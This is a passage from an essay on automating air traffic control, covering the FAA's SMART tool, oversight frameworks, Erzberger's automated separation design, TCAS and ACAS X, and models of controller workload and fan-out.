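The FAA is now trying a large version of the human-centred arrangement. On 22 June 2026 it awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a contract for two linked planning programs. According to the FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026), Flow Management Data and Services will become the core system at its national command centre, which balances traffic against capacity. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) will use the same data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) gives the contract's length as 12 years.

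SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints to predict traffic flows and where they will conflict. The FAA wants to identify delays and unused airspace days, weeks or months ahead. It says staff now often have to gather this information from numerous screens and spreadsheets. The software is therefore mainly a tool for planning traffic in advance, rather than for helping controllers separate aircraft minute by minute.

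The FAA started using SMART around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International on 21 September, and extended it to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output, which draws on about 200 streams of data, and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

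Formally, this satisfies Billings's axiom, since no aircraft turns on SMART's recommendation alone. The FAA says the software cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. But in Ryan's account, a local manager can reject a recommendation, not the controller who has to work the resulting traffic.

By 10 November the FAA credited SMART with helping to find better routes for 180 flights, each of which saved about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel on average. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, in a country with more than 45,000 a day, although SMART covered only part of the airspace for most of that time. The figures suggest the advice was useful to those flights, but they don't show how often the advice was poor or whether anyone caught the poor advice.

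The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, complained that it had no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation, BigGo Finance reported. Human-centred designers would consider this a serious omission, because the people who do the work know best what they need to see and when they would want to refuse. The chief executives of Delta and American backed the tool, though airlines had warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations. In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) reported the separate criticism that the software will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

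More than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA on 9 October asking it to suspend the system until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period. If that period began with the launch, the FAA expanded the system nationwide little more than halfway through it. Twenty-four House Democrats sent another letter on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they had still received no substantive evidence of proper validation and wanted to know how air traffic control would keep running if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

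Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to ground flights across the country for more than four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This separation made it easy to rule out the new software. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that officials had found problems with ageing equipment. Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, quotes the union's president as saying, "When the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do." Resilience engineers would recognise the point, though "never" is a union leader's exaggeration.

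### Oversight in three layers

The dispute over SMART is partly about who should check such a system, and when. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding this, developed from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system, and intervene when necessary, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. Appointing an overseer counts as oversight only if it makes harm rarer or milder.

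The framework separates a task from its oversight and divides the oversight into at least three layers. In each layer, people repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues work through an air traffic control example in which AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts flight paths and collisions, and recommends ways to avoid the collisions.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
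|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Alerts, predicted flight paths, workload | Accept, change or reject advice; switch off a faulty function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, developers | Patterns of error, logs of accepted and rejected advice | Retrain or redesign the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, auditors | Audits, incident reports, gaps in the evidence | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system |

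The layers depend on one another. A controller who sees the software suggest solving one conflict by creating another can reject the suggestion at once, but cannot find out why the software made it. An engineer can find the cause if the system has logged the wind estimate and the aircraft performance data behind the prediction. If controllers in several sectors report the same fault, the developers can correct it for all of them.

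Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires an option that is feasible in the time available and people able to use it. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of that ability, along with authority and skill. The reports of retaliation at the FAA therefore matter for human control, because staff who fear for their jobs may hesitate to reject the system's advice or to report its mistakes.

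Public statements about SMART have focused on the real-time layer, with assurances that people make the final decision, but the lawmakers are asking about the other two layers. According to the example, most air traffic organisations often require system changes to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them in practice. The FAA may well have done something comparable, but by late November it had not convinced the lawmakers of this.

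The framework is a tool for planning and documentation, and the evidence for it is thin so far. Its creators filled in the template themselves for four fields, including hiring and insulin delivery, and found that doing so exposed gaps. In the hiring case, two overseers might each have left a problem for the other to handle. Nobody has yet compared systems designed with and without the template.

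### When the machine supplies the picture

The authority to overrule an automated system is of little use to people who know the situation only through that system. In the air traffic control example, controllers are free to reject any recommendation, but the AI can work so independently that they no longer need to simulate flight paths in their heads. They would need that same mental simulation to judge whether a recommendation was sound. Controllers who have stopped doing it still have the authority that Billings demanded, but may have little basis for using it.

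Local managers who receive SMART's advice could be in a similar position. The system combines about 200 data streams, and two groups of FAA staff handle each recommendation before it reaches a manager. A manager who doubts the recommendation must weigh local knowledge against a forecast that nobody could reproduce by hand. Managers will usually find it easier to accept the recommendation, and the outcome will be recorded as a human decision.

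Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Explanations help only partly, because they do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. Using AI can also erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Experiments are needed to measure how often people who mostly monitor miss a fault, but someone with nothing to compare the advice against will clearly miss most faults.

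Defenders of human-centred automation can answer that dependence on machines is not new. Controllers have relied on radar for generations and cannot look out of the window to check it. They stay in control because pilots report their positions, flight strips record the instructions, and controllers make each instruction safe on its own, which limits the damage if the radar picture is slightly wrong. The remedy is therefore to keep a second source of information that does not pass through the same software. Controllers using SMART have such a source at present. If SMART sends a flight down a poor route, they can still separate the aircraft with radar and radio, and the result is usually delay. More worryingly, a bad forecast could send too many aircraft into one sector, but supervisors can see this in advance and split the sector or restrict the flow.

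An organisation can also check whether people can overrule the system in practice by looking at how often they reject its advice and whether they were correct to do so. A low rejection rate is inconclusive by itself, since the advice may simply be good. Planting a few faulty recommendations in a training simulator would be more informative. If controllers accept them, their authority is only formal and the design needs improvement.

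This answer is convincing for planning, where people have hours or days and other ways to check. It is weaker for advice on conflicts a few minutes away, because checking that advice independently is largely the mental work the software was supposed to save. To keep its controllers able to do that work, an air traffic service must have them handle some traffic without the software, and so give up part of the software's benefit.

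## The view that machines should take over the time-critical decisions

Some engineers think computers should make the time-critical decisions in air traffic control while people set the goals and rules. A person can attend to only so many aircraft at once and needs several seconds to react in an emergency. Requiring a person to make every decision limits how much traffic the airspace can carry and makes flying more dangerous when a collision is seconds away. Making controllers handle some traffic without software, so that they stay in practice, is worthwhile only if they will go on separating aircraft themselves.

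### Attention as the limit on traffic

In *Transforming the NAS* (2004), the NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger set out the capacity argument in detail. A controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector. Crowded sectors are usually split, but each part must leave its controller enough room to turn aircraft, and every new boundary adds coordination with a neighbouring sector. Erzberger thought that further splitting would gain little in regions such as the American Northeast, and that advisory software would add only a little capacity. Yet a preliminary study had suggested that the airspace could hold several times as much traffic if the legal separation minimum were the only limit.

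The limit also affects routes. Controllers keep many flights off their most efficient paths to make dense traffic manageable. According to Erzberger's slides, *A Vision of the Future ATM System*, they cannot relax these restrictions in heavy traffic, because freer routing would add to their workload.

Erzberger expected demand to at least double by 2020. American traffic grew far less than that, even before the pandemic, so the case was less urgent than it looked. But a shortage of controllers creates the same problem without any growth in traffic, and *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground Movement* reports that air traffic services already struggle to find enough controllers.

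### Automated separation, step by step

Erzberger's design, the Advanced Airspace Concept, puts two programs on the ground and keeps TCAS on board as the last defence.

The larger program, the Automated Trajectory Server, stores the path assigned to every aircraft in its airspace. It predicts where each aircraft will be from its flight plan, its climb and descent performance and a model of the atmosphere. At each radar update, roughly every 12 seconds, it searches for pairs of aircraft that would come too close within the next 20 minutes. When it finds a pair, it calculates a new path for one of them. The new path must resolve the conflict without causing another, respect any traffic restrictions and return the aircraft to its original route.

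The server sends this path to the cockpit by data link, a digital channel that replaces spoken instructions. The pilot replies that the crew will comply, and the server updates its records. The exchange should normally take less than two minutes.

Pilots can also request changes. If two crews approaching a line of storms ask to fly through the same gap at nearly the same time, the server alters their routes just enough to keep them apart, whereas a controller today might have to close a large block of airspace. Controllers can propose changes too, such as moving a whole flow of traffic around bad weather. But no change from either takes effect until the server approves it. Erzberger's design thus reverses the arrangement Billings wanted, in which the machine proposes and the controller decides.

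Erzberger did not trust the server on its own because it would probably need more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to verify rigorously. The second program, TSAFE, would have about 20,000 lines, run on separate computers and share no software with the server. It looks only about three minutes ahead, projecting one path for each aircraft that follows the flight plan and another that continues the current motion. It then checks all four combinations of paths for every pair of aircraft. This can reveal, for example, that an aircraft descending towards its assigned level would hit another just below if it failed to level off.

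TSAFE normally waits while the server looks for a better solution. If none has arrived a minute or two before the aircraft would lose separation, TSAFE sends a simple instruction to climb, descend or turn. This keeps the aircraft clear of others for about four minutes but does not bring it back to its route.

Controllers would no longer be responsible for separating aircraft that have the data link. They would manage traffic flows, deal with unusual events and separate aircraft whose equipment had failed. Erzberger estimated that an early version would raise capacity by up to 30%, and that a mature one would raise it by 100 to 200% and cut separation errors by 90%.

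These figures are projections. The estimate for errors comes from a safety analysis that combined historical data with assumptions about future traffic, and Erzberger said only further testing could show how safe the system would be. The evidence that TSAFE could detect conflicts was firmer. When researchers replayed recorded losses of separation through the software, it gave earlier warnings than the existing alarm and missed fewer cases. NASA later simulated automated separation with higher traffic, but no air traffic service has put the full design into operation.

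### Proactive computing

In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000), a former director of the information technology office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a parallel argument for everyday computing. He observed that industry would ship about 150 million laptops, desktops and servers that year, but more than eight billion processors in all, most of them inside other objects. If networked computers came to outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, nobody could attend to each of them.

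The other part of the argument was speed. An antilock brake senses that a wheel is about to lock and releases the pressure faster than a driver could. Tennenhouse expected many more devices of this kind, which sense their surroundings, change them and then sense the result. People would have to move from "in the loop" to "above the loop", where they would supervise and set policy. Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) repeated that they wanted systems that people would supervise rather than control directly or automate completely.

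One of Tennenhouse's technical suggestions resembles Erzberger's two programs. A simple controller would keep a system within limits known to be safe, and more complex software, whose behaviour nobody could fully guarantee, would handle the details within those limits. In a home, for example, a heating program could learn any pattern as long as a separate device stopped the boiler from overheating.

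Few household decisions are urgent, so the need for speed justifies very little automation in the home. A safety switch has to cut the current within a fraction of a second when someone touches a live wire, but a heating system can wait for its owner to answer. The number of devices justifies much more automation, because nobody wants to approve every action of a hundred devices. That is a reason to let people set general rules, but not to hide from them what the devices did. Tennenhouse left delegation, safety and accountability outside the scope of the article.

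### TCAS

Airliners have carried a machine that makes urgent decisions since around 1990. About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply itself normally contains its altitude. From successive replies TCAS works out how fast the gap is closing, and from that the approximate time left before the aircraft are closest:

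time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

Two jets flying head-on, each at 480 knots, approach each other at 960 knots. At cruising altitude, TCAS can issue an instruction to climb or descend when about 35 seconds remain, at which point these two jets are just over 9 nautical miles apart. Slower aircraft could safely come much closer before an alarm. The time remaining is a poor measure when two aircraft on almost parallel courses drift together, because they approach each other so slowly that plenty of time seems to remain even when they are very close. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance.

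A first alert prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, allowing about five seconds for the pilot to react. It generally picks the direction that gives more vertical distance, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough. It does not command turns, because its measurement of the other aircraft's direction is too rough.

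If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must not choose the same direction. The unit that chooses first sends the other a message limiting its choice. For example, if one aircraft is going to climb, the other must not pass above it. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. Crews and controllers play no part in this exchange.

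The machine decides, but in most aircraft a pilot still has to carry out the manoeuvre. Pilots can disobey, as one crew did over Überlingen. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined recorded responses to climb advisories around Boston. Only about one pilot in eight responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed, and nearly a quarter manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Some had probably seen the other aircraft and judged for themselves. Even so, the finding supports automating the manoeuvre as well. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies the advisory itself.

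TCAS is good evidence that a machine can make a time-critical decision, but the decision is narrow. TCAS has to find a vertical maneuver that avoids one or a few nearby aircraft. It can ignore fuel, schedules and the agreement with the next sector, all of which a controller has to consider when making decisions a few minutes earlier.

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of rules and thresholds. Over the years they added exceptions for awkward encounters, until changing one rule could have unexpected effects on others. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes its successor, ACAS X, which Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA. People specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer, rather than an engineer, works out the best action for each situation.

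The designers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerting the crew, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, second by second. For every combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time remaining and current advisory, it calculates the expected penalty for each possible action and stores the results in a large table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation from its sensors, looks up the expected penalties and chooses the action with the lowest one.

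In a simplified example, a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. If alerting the crew now would reduce the chance of a collision from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.03 without an alert and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 with one, so ACAS X alerts. If an alert would only reduce the chance from 0.8% to 0.2%, the expected penalty is 0.008 without an alert and 0.012 with one, so ACAS X waits and checks again a second later.

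In simulated encounters, the optimised logic of ACAS X prevented more collisions than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. Standards bodies published specifications for ACAS X in 2018. Its logic table does not change in service, so the system does not learn from the flights it protects.

A pilot can learn roughly when TCAS will issue an advisory, because its rules contain time thresholds. ACAS X has no such threshold. It alerts when one sum drops below another, and no pilot could reconstruct that calculation. In Grote's terms, the system has become less transparent to its user. The practical loss seems small, though, since pilots have almost no time to examine a TCAS advisory either, and their task with both systems is to follow a vertical command.

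The change matters more to the engineers and accident investigators who have to explain an alert. They can read a rule and argue about it, but they can only test a table with millions of entries or prove properties of it. They gain a short, explicit list of what the system is meant to avoid, which was hard to extract from the old rules. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out mathematically when an advisory would be safe under stated assumptions, and found that an early version of the table disagreed with their result in some situations. Specialists can therefore check optimised logic even though they cannot follow it like a list of instructions, but they do this work long before a pilot needs the answer.

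### Putting machines through a trainee's examination

Separating aircraft minute by minute is a much broader job, and Carvell and colleagues have tested how well software does it. They come from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Earlier research often simplified the task to suit a particular technique. Marc Brittain and Peng Wei (2019), for example, used reinforcement learning to train software that resolved nearly all conflicts in a dense simulated sector, but it could only change the aircraft's speeds. Carvell and colleagues instead adapted the examination that NATS gives trainee controllers at the end of a five-month basic course, whose content follows from British regulation.

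The programs could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. In the examination, instructors watched them work through three half-hour exercises they had not seen before. The instructors graded safety, planning, coordination with other sectors and controlling (instructing aircraft effectively). A separate assessor then read the instructors' reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill to pass.

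Hawk follows its experts' rules, while Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and continually adjusts the paths with an evolutionary search, which generates variations and keeps the better ones. Neither candidate was a learned model. The team tested both in January 2025, revised Hawk and tested it again in August. In the table, "yes" means the assessor judged the skill satisfactory.

| Program and test | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
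|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hawk improved quickly because its developers learned what to fix from the instructors' written comments. In January some aircraft entered the next sector at the wrong level, but in August every aircraft reached the agreed level. The developers had also changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance.

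The assessors recorded no loss of separation for either program. The failures in safety arose because NATS also requires each instruction to be safe on its own, even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in this way.

This standard matters for machines too, although one could object that it suits people better. A controller may become distracted, whereas a computer that rechecks every pair of aircraft every few seconds can send a correction as long as it and its data link keep working. If they stop, traffic that was safe only because another instruction was coming is no longer safe.

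The grades look fairly trustworthy. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some controlled by people and some by programs. Their rankings agreed moderately well (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64), and they were about as consistent in judging machines as in judging people. But the examination was easier than the real job. It left out spoken communication and fixed the agreements with other sectors in advance, and the researchers could switch off the wind. Even a pass would have put Hawk only at the level of a trainee finishing a first course. It would also have been weak evidence about learned programs, which may do better or fail in other ways.

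*AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from the German aerospace centre DLR, reports exercises in which European controllers working with a "digital controller" safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity, the traffic limit used in planning. The software is meant to let one person do work that two usually share. A gain of a quarter is larger than the word "modest" in Erzberger's slides suggests, but still far from a doubling.

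### ARGOS and the case for skipping the middle stage

The closest European counterpart to Erzberger's proposal is ARGOS, a prototype at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre. The centre controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, and its existing tools detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that will also propose the best solutions to controllers and could carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

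Peter Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* compares two routes to full automation. On the first, the machine takes over more and more tasks in all kinds of traffic, which inevitably leads to a stage at which it makes most decisions and controllers mainly watch it. On the second, the machine takes over completely in a limited setting, which then expands. The centre chose the second route to avoid that intermediate stage. The machine would separate aircraft in basic situations, while controllers would keep the complex ones, with software to support their decisions.

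Under the requirements, the machine must keep traffic free of conflicts with a margin that grows with uncertainty, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 nautical miles one minute ahead and 8 nautical miles eight minutes ahead. Within that limit, it should send aircraft straight to their exit points, let them climb early and descend late, and avoid constantly changing its solution. After sending a new altitude by data link, the ground system would check the altitude the crew had selected in the cockpit.

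Hendrickx argued that controllers would have less routine work and more time for difficult traffic and simulator training. The project involved controllers from the start and prepared a legal case in which liability would shift from operators towards organisations and manufacturers. Here, people who want more automation propose something close to what Grote recommends.

ARGOS was still not in operation when Carvell and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026, and it relied on hand-designed methods to solve conflicts. Machine learning had a smaller planned role, which was to predict how fast aircraft would climb and fly. Development was continuing in May, when EUROCONTROL (2026) advertised for a programmer to work on the project's controller displays.

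Governments are moving more cautiously. The American transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, promised "a slow roll into the airspace" with AI that gives controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). A participant in the FAA's programme told Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*) that the programme was not focused on "safety critical functions". Europe's master plan allows 20 years for a gradual increase in automation (Dubois, *Europe Bets On Automation To Improve Air Traffic Capacity And Safety*), the approach that Hendrickx's team wanted to avoid.

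### Rare events, mixed traffic and failures

Critics doubt that designers can foresee enough of what happens in the sky. Weyer recalls that the roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to program a robot for every situation it might meet in a building, but the robot could not cope with ordinary changes in light and shadow. Brooks then gave simple devices a few rules for reacting to whatever they sensed, which worked much better.

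Advocates can similarly argue that TSAFE can detect a conflict without determining why an aircraft has failed to level off, because it only needs to establish that the aircraft's present motion leads towards another. Erzberger would also restrict the automation to airspace where it had met a set standard, and ARGOS would begin with simple traffic. This reply works for many surprises, but a person or system must first decide which flights are simple, and a simple flight can become complicated in seconds. For example, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure has to descend at once through levels that other aircraft are using. A controller who was not handling that flight would then have to take it over during the emergency.

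A more practical difficulty is that aircraft without a data link would still need a controller to speak to them, so a person and a machine would be directing traffic in the same airspace. Erzberger therefore estimates that the early version would increase capacity by between zero and 30%, depending on the share of aircraft with a data link. The proposed remedy is to start above about 37,000 feet, mostly with equipped aircraft, and let controllers decide whether to admit others. This would probably work technically, but airlines might have to buy equipment or accept worse routes before they saw much benefit. TCAS has a milder version of the problem. It can avoid an aircraft that has only a transponder, but the two aircraft can't coordinate their maneuvers, and it can't detect an aircraft without a transponder.

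The hardest objection is that controllers may be unable to take over when the automation stops. The mature design would merge three to five sectors into one and carry two or three times today's traffic. If three sectors of 15 aircraft each were merged and traffic doubled, the new sector would contain 90 aircraft. Controllers could not separate that many by the old methods, and the paper on ground movement warns that people working with automation may have lost awareness of the traffic and be unable to take back control quickly.

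Erzberger's answer is that the server would normally have given every aircraft a path free of conflicts for the next 10 to 20 minutes, so traffic could continue safely through a short interruption without controllers having to take over within seconds. If the server stayed down, TSAFE would take over, with TCAS as its backup. This is better than relying on a bored supervisor to step in when the system fails, and it applies the NATS principle of leaving aircraft safe without further instructions, at least for a while.

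The argument is less convincing for a long failure. TSAFE's instructions take aircraft off their routes and do not return them, so after half an hour somebody would have to sort out the traffic. The layers run separate software, but they are not fully independent. The server and TSAFE use the same surveillance data, and all three systems rely on the altitude that each aircraft reports, so a false altitude could mislead all of them. Advocates could add independent sensors and limit traffic to what controllers could recover by hand, but that limit would remove much of the extra capacity that justified the automation.

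## How many aircraft or machines can one person control?

Erzberger put the limit at about 15 aircraft per controller, and much of the case for automated separation depends on that number. Controllers have limited time and attention, but the number of aircraft they can handle can vary several-fold with the traffic, the tools and how an organisation divides the work. If the number were fixed, the airspace could take more traffic only with more sectors or with machines that do the separating.

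### Why the work grows faster than the traffic

A conflict involves two aircraft, so the number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs. Each of *n* aircraft can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so

number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2.

Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, and 30 aircraft form 435. Doubling the traffic therefore more than quadruples the pairs.

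Controllers do not check all 105 pairs one by one. Two aircraft cruising at different levels are already separated, so a controller can dismiss them after a glance at their altitudes. Two aircraft that have passed each other need no more thought. Most flights also follow regular routes, so conflicts tend to recur where those routes cross or merge, and controllers learn to watch these places.

Suppose 15 aircraft are cruising at five levels, three to a level. Each level has three pairs, so the controller has 15 pairs to consider instead of 105. With 30 aircraft at the same five levels, each level has six aircraft and 15 pairs, for a total of 75. Sorting by level eliminates most of the pairs, but doubling the traffic still multiplies the remaining pairs by five. Climbing and descending aircraft add more pairs because they pass through several levels. Sorting also works only while aircraft do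 what the controller expects.

### The 36-second rule

From 1995 until 2018 the FAA worked out how much traffic an en route sector could take from a single quantity, the average time a flight spends in it. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) sets out the values in a table, with 5 aircraft for a sector that flights cross in three minutes, 10 for six minutes, 15 for nine, and never more than 18. The order gives no formula, but up to the cap every value equals the flight time divided by 36 seconds, rounded to the nearest whole number:

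threshold = average flight time in seconds / 36, with a maximum of 18.

If flights take eight minutes to cross a sector, the threshold is 480 / 36 = 13.3, or 13 aircraft. If they take 20 minutes, the same calculation gives 33, but the threshold is capped at 18.

Dividing by 36 seconds amounts to assuming that a controller can accept a new aircraft every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour. When aircraft arrive at that rate and each stays for eight minutes, about 13 are present at any time. So the rule reflects the work of receiving aircraft and passing them on, and does not account for conflicts between them, except perhaps through the cap.

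The threshold triggered a warning and was not a legal maximum. The warning ideally came an hour or more ahead, so that traffic managers could check the forecast and decide whether to restrict the flow. Facilities could move the threshold by up to three aircraft in either direction, and further if the traffic managers and controllers' representatives agreed. FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) announced a replacement method, based on workload and developed with the research organisation MITRE. The old method ignored differences in complexity between sectors and did not cover the combinations of sectors that one team often handles. The current order, FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, still treats the number as a trigger for a warning.

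### Adding up the controller's time

A fuller calculation comes from Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*. They express workload as the share of available time in which a controller is busy, and they divide the work into four kinds of task:

- Background tasks, such as checking the weather forecast, take a fixed share of time however many aircraft are present.
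- Transition tasks arise once for each flight, when it enters or leaves the sector.
- Recurring tasks, such as scanning the traffic, come round again for as long as the flight stays.
- Conflict tasks include detecting a conflict, turning an aircraft and putting it back on its route.

Adding them together gives

workload = background + (t × N / T) + (r × N / P) + (c × conflict rate).

*N* is the average number of aircraft, *T* is the time a flight spends in the sector, and *P* is the interval between routine checks on each aircraft. Each transition takes time *t*, each check takes *r*, and each conflict takes *c*. The first three terms grow at most in proportion to the traffic. The conflict rate is roughly proportional to the square of the traffic divided by the volume of the sector, because conflicts occur between pairs of aircraft.

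In the worked example, flights take 20 minutes to cross a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles. Each transition takes the controller 15 seconds, each conflict takes 50 seconds, and each aircraft needs a two-second check every five minutes. The table applies the formula to this sector at three levels of traffic and shows the share of the controller's time spent on each kind of task.

| Aircraft | Background | Transition | Recurring | Conflict | Total |
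|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
| 32 | 10% | 40% | 21% | 149% | 220% |

In earlier simulations, controllers reported that a sector was full when they were busy about 80% of the time. This sector reaches that level at 16 aircraft, close to Erzberger's 15. At 32 aircraft, the work would keep more than two people busy all the time.

Welch and colleagues compared the model with peak traffic in 455 sectors in and around the north-eastern United States. Only ten sectors had peaks above their modelled capacity. The comparison shows that the model can describe real traffic with plausible task times, but it is not an independent test, because they had adjusted some of those times to fit the same peaks. Many of the sectors were also far from full, which makes the small number of exceptions weaker evidence for the model.

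The model and the 36-second rule differ most in small sectors. For example, a jet crosses a long, narrow sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles in a little over five minutes. The 36-second rule would allow eight or nine aircraft there, while the model, with the same task times as before, allows five, because aircraft in so small a space come into conflict more often. In 2007 the model's results suggested that the FAA's thresholds were too low in large sectors, but *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) found that the FAA's method was accurate for most sectors and allowed too many aircraft in small and large ones.

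Even a good model of this kind treats all flights in a sector as much alike. Twelve aircraft cruising in two parallel streams are easier to handle than 12 that are climbing, descending and turning around a storm. Researchers have tried to measure this difference in traffic complexity. The best-known measure is dynamic density, which Irene Laudeman and colleagues developed with NASA in the 1990s. It combines the aircraft count with factors such as how many aircraft are changing heading, speed or altitude and how many are close together, and it weights each factor by its effect on the workload that controllers report. Such a measure can distinguish easy traffic from hard traffic when the number of aircraft is the same, but weights that fit one sector may not fit another. None of these methods gives a maximum number of aircraft that applies everywhere.

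### Splitting the sector or removing the conflicts

In the workload model, splitting a busy sector between two teams doubles the number of controllers but lets them handle only about a third more traffic. If planners cut the example sector in half across the direction of flow, each half reaches the 80% limit at between 10 and 11 aircraft, or about 21 in total. Conflicts are easier to manage because each controller has fewer aircraft to keep apart, but the extra coordination offsets part of this gain. Each flight has to be received twice, and each team has its own background work.

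Removing a task from the controller has a larger effect. If software resolved every conflict in the undivided sector and nothing else changed, a controller would reach 80% at about 36 aircraft instead of 16. This calculation leaves out the work of monitoring the software and handling whatever it could not solve, which someone would have to do in practice.

*Toward Automated Air Traffic Control* (2012) describes a series of simulations by Thomas Prevot and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, in which experienced controllers worked en route traffic at up to two or three times the usual density. Software looked for conflicts, calculated solutions and sent the routine ones to the aircraft by data link. It also did much of the routine work of transferring aircraft between sectors. If a solution would have moved an aircraft further than preset limits allowed, the software referred it to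 the controller, who also handled pilots' requests and other exceptions.

The controllers' workload generally stayed manageable at traffic densities that nobody could have handled by hand. But in the 2010 simulation, conflicts that appeared at short notice sometimes ended in a loss of separation, especially when aircraft were climbing or descending through complicated traffic. When a conflict appears this late, a controller who has left the routine traffic to software has little time to work out what is happening.

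The simulations are good evidence that a ceiling of about 15 aircraft does not apply to every controller in every arrangement. But the controllers' job had changed. They were responsible for many more aircraft while personally separating only a few, and the simulations don't establish whether they could have taken over the rest after a failure. The losses at short notice also suggest that there may be a second limit, set by how many exceptions can arise at once.

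### Fan-out and the cost of waiting

Robotics researchers have a name for the number of machines that one person can supervise, which is fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. An operator who serves the machines in rotation can manage

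fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose a surveying drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs one minute of the operator's time. Fan-out is then (9 + 1) / 1 = 10. While the operator attends to one drone, the other nine fly unattended.

The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time. In practice, two may need it in the same minute, so a queue forms. If the flying and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of the ten drones will wait about two minutes on average for the operator.

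Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting times to the formula. One is the time that a machine spends in the queue. Another is the time lost because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, or has to work out afresh what it was doing:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + awareness time) + 1.

With a two-minute wait in the queue and no awareness delay, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. This is too low, because the wait is that long only with ten drones and shrinks with fewer. With six drones, the wait is about 43 seconds and the formula gives 9 / (1 + 0.72) + 1 = 6.2, so the operator can manage about six drones, not ten. If the operator also takes a minute to notice each request, the number drops to four, even though the drones and the operator's skill in handling each request have not changed.

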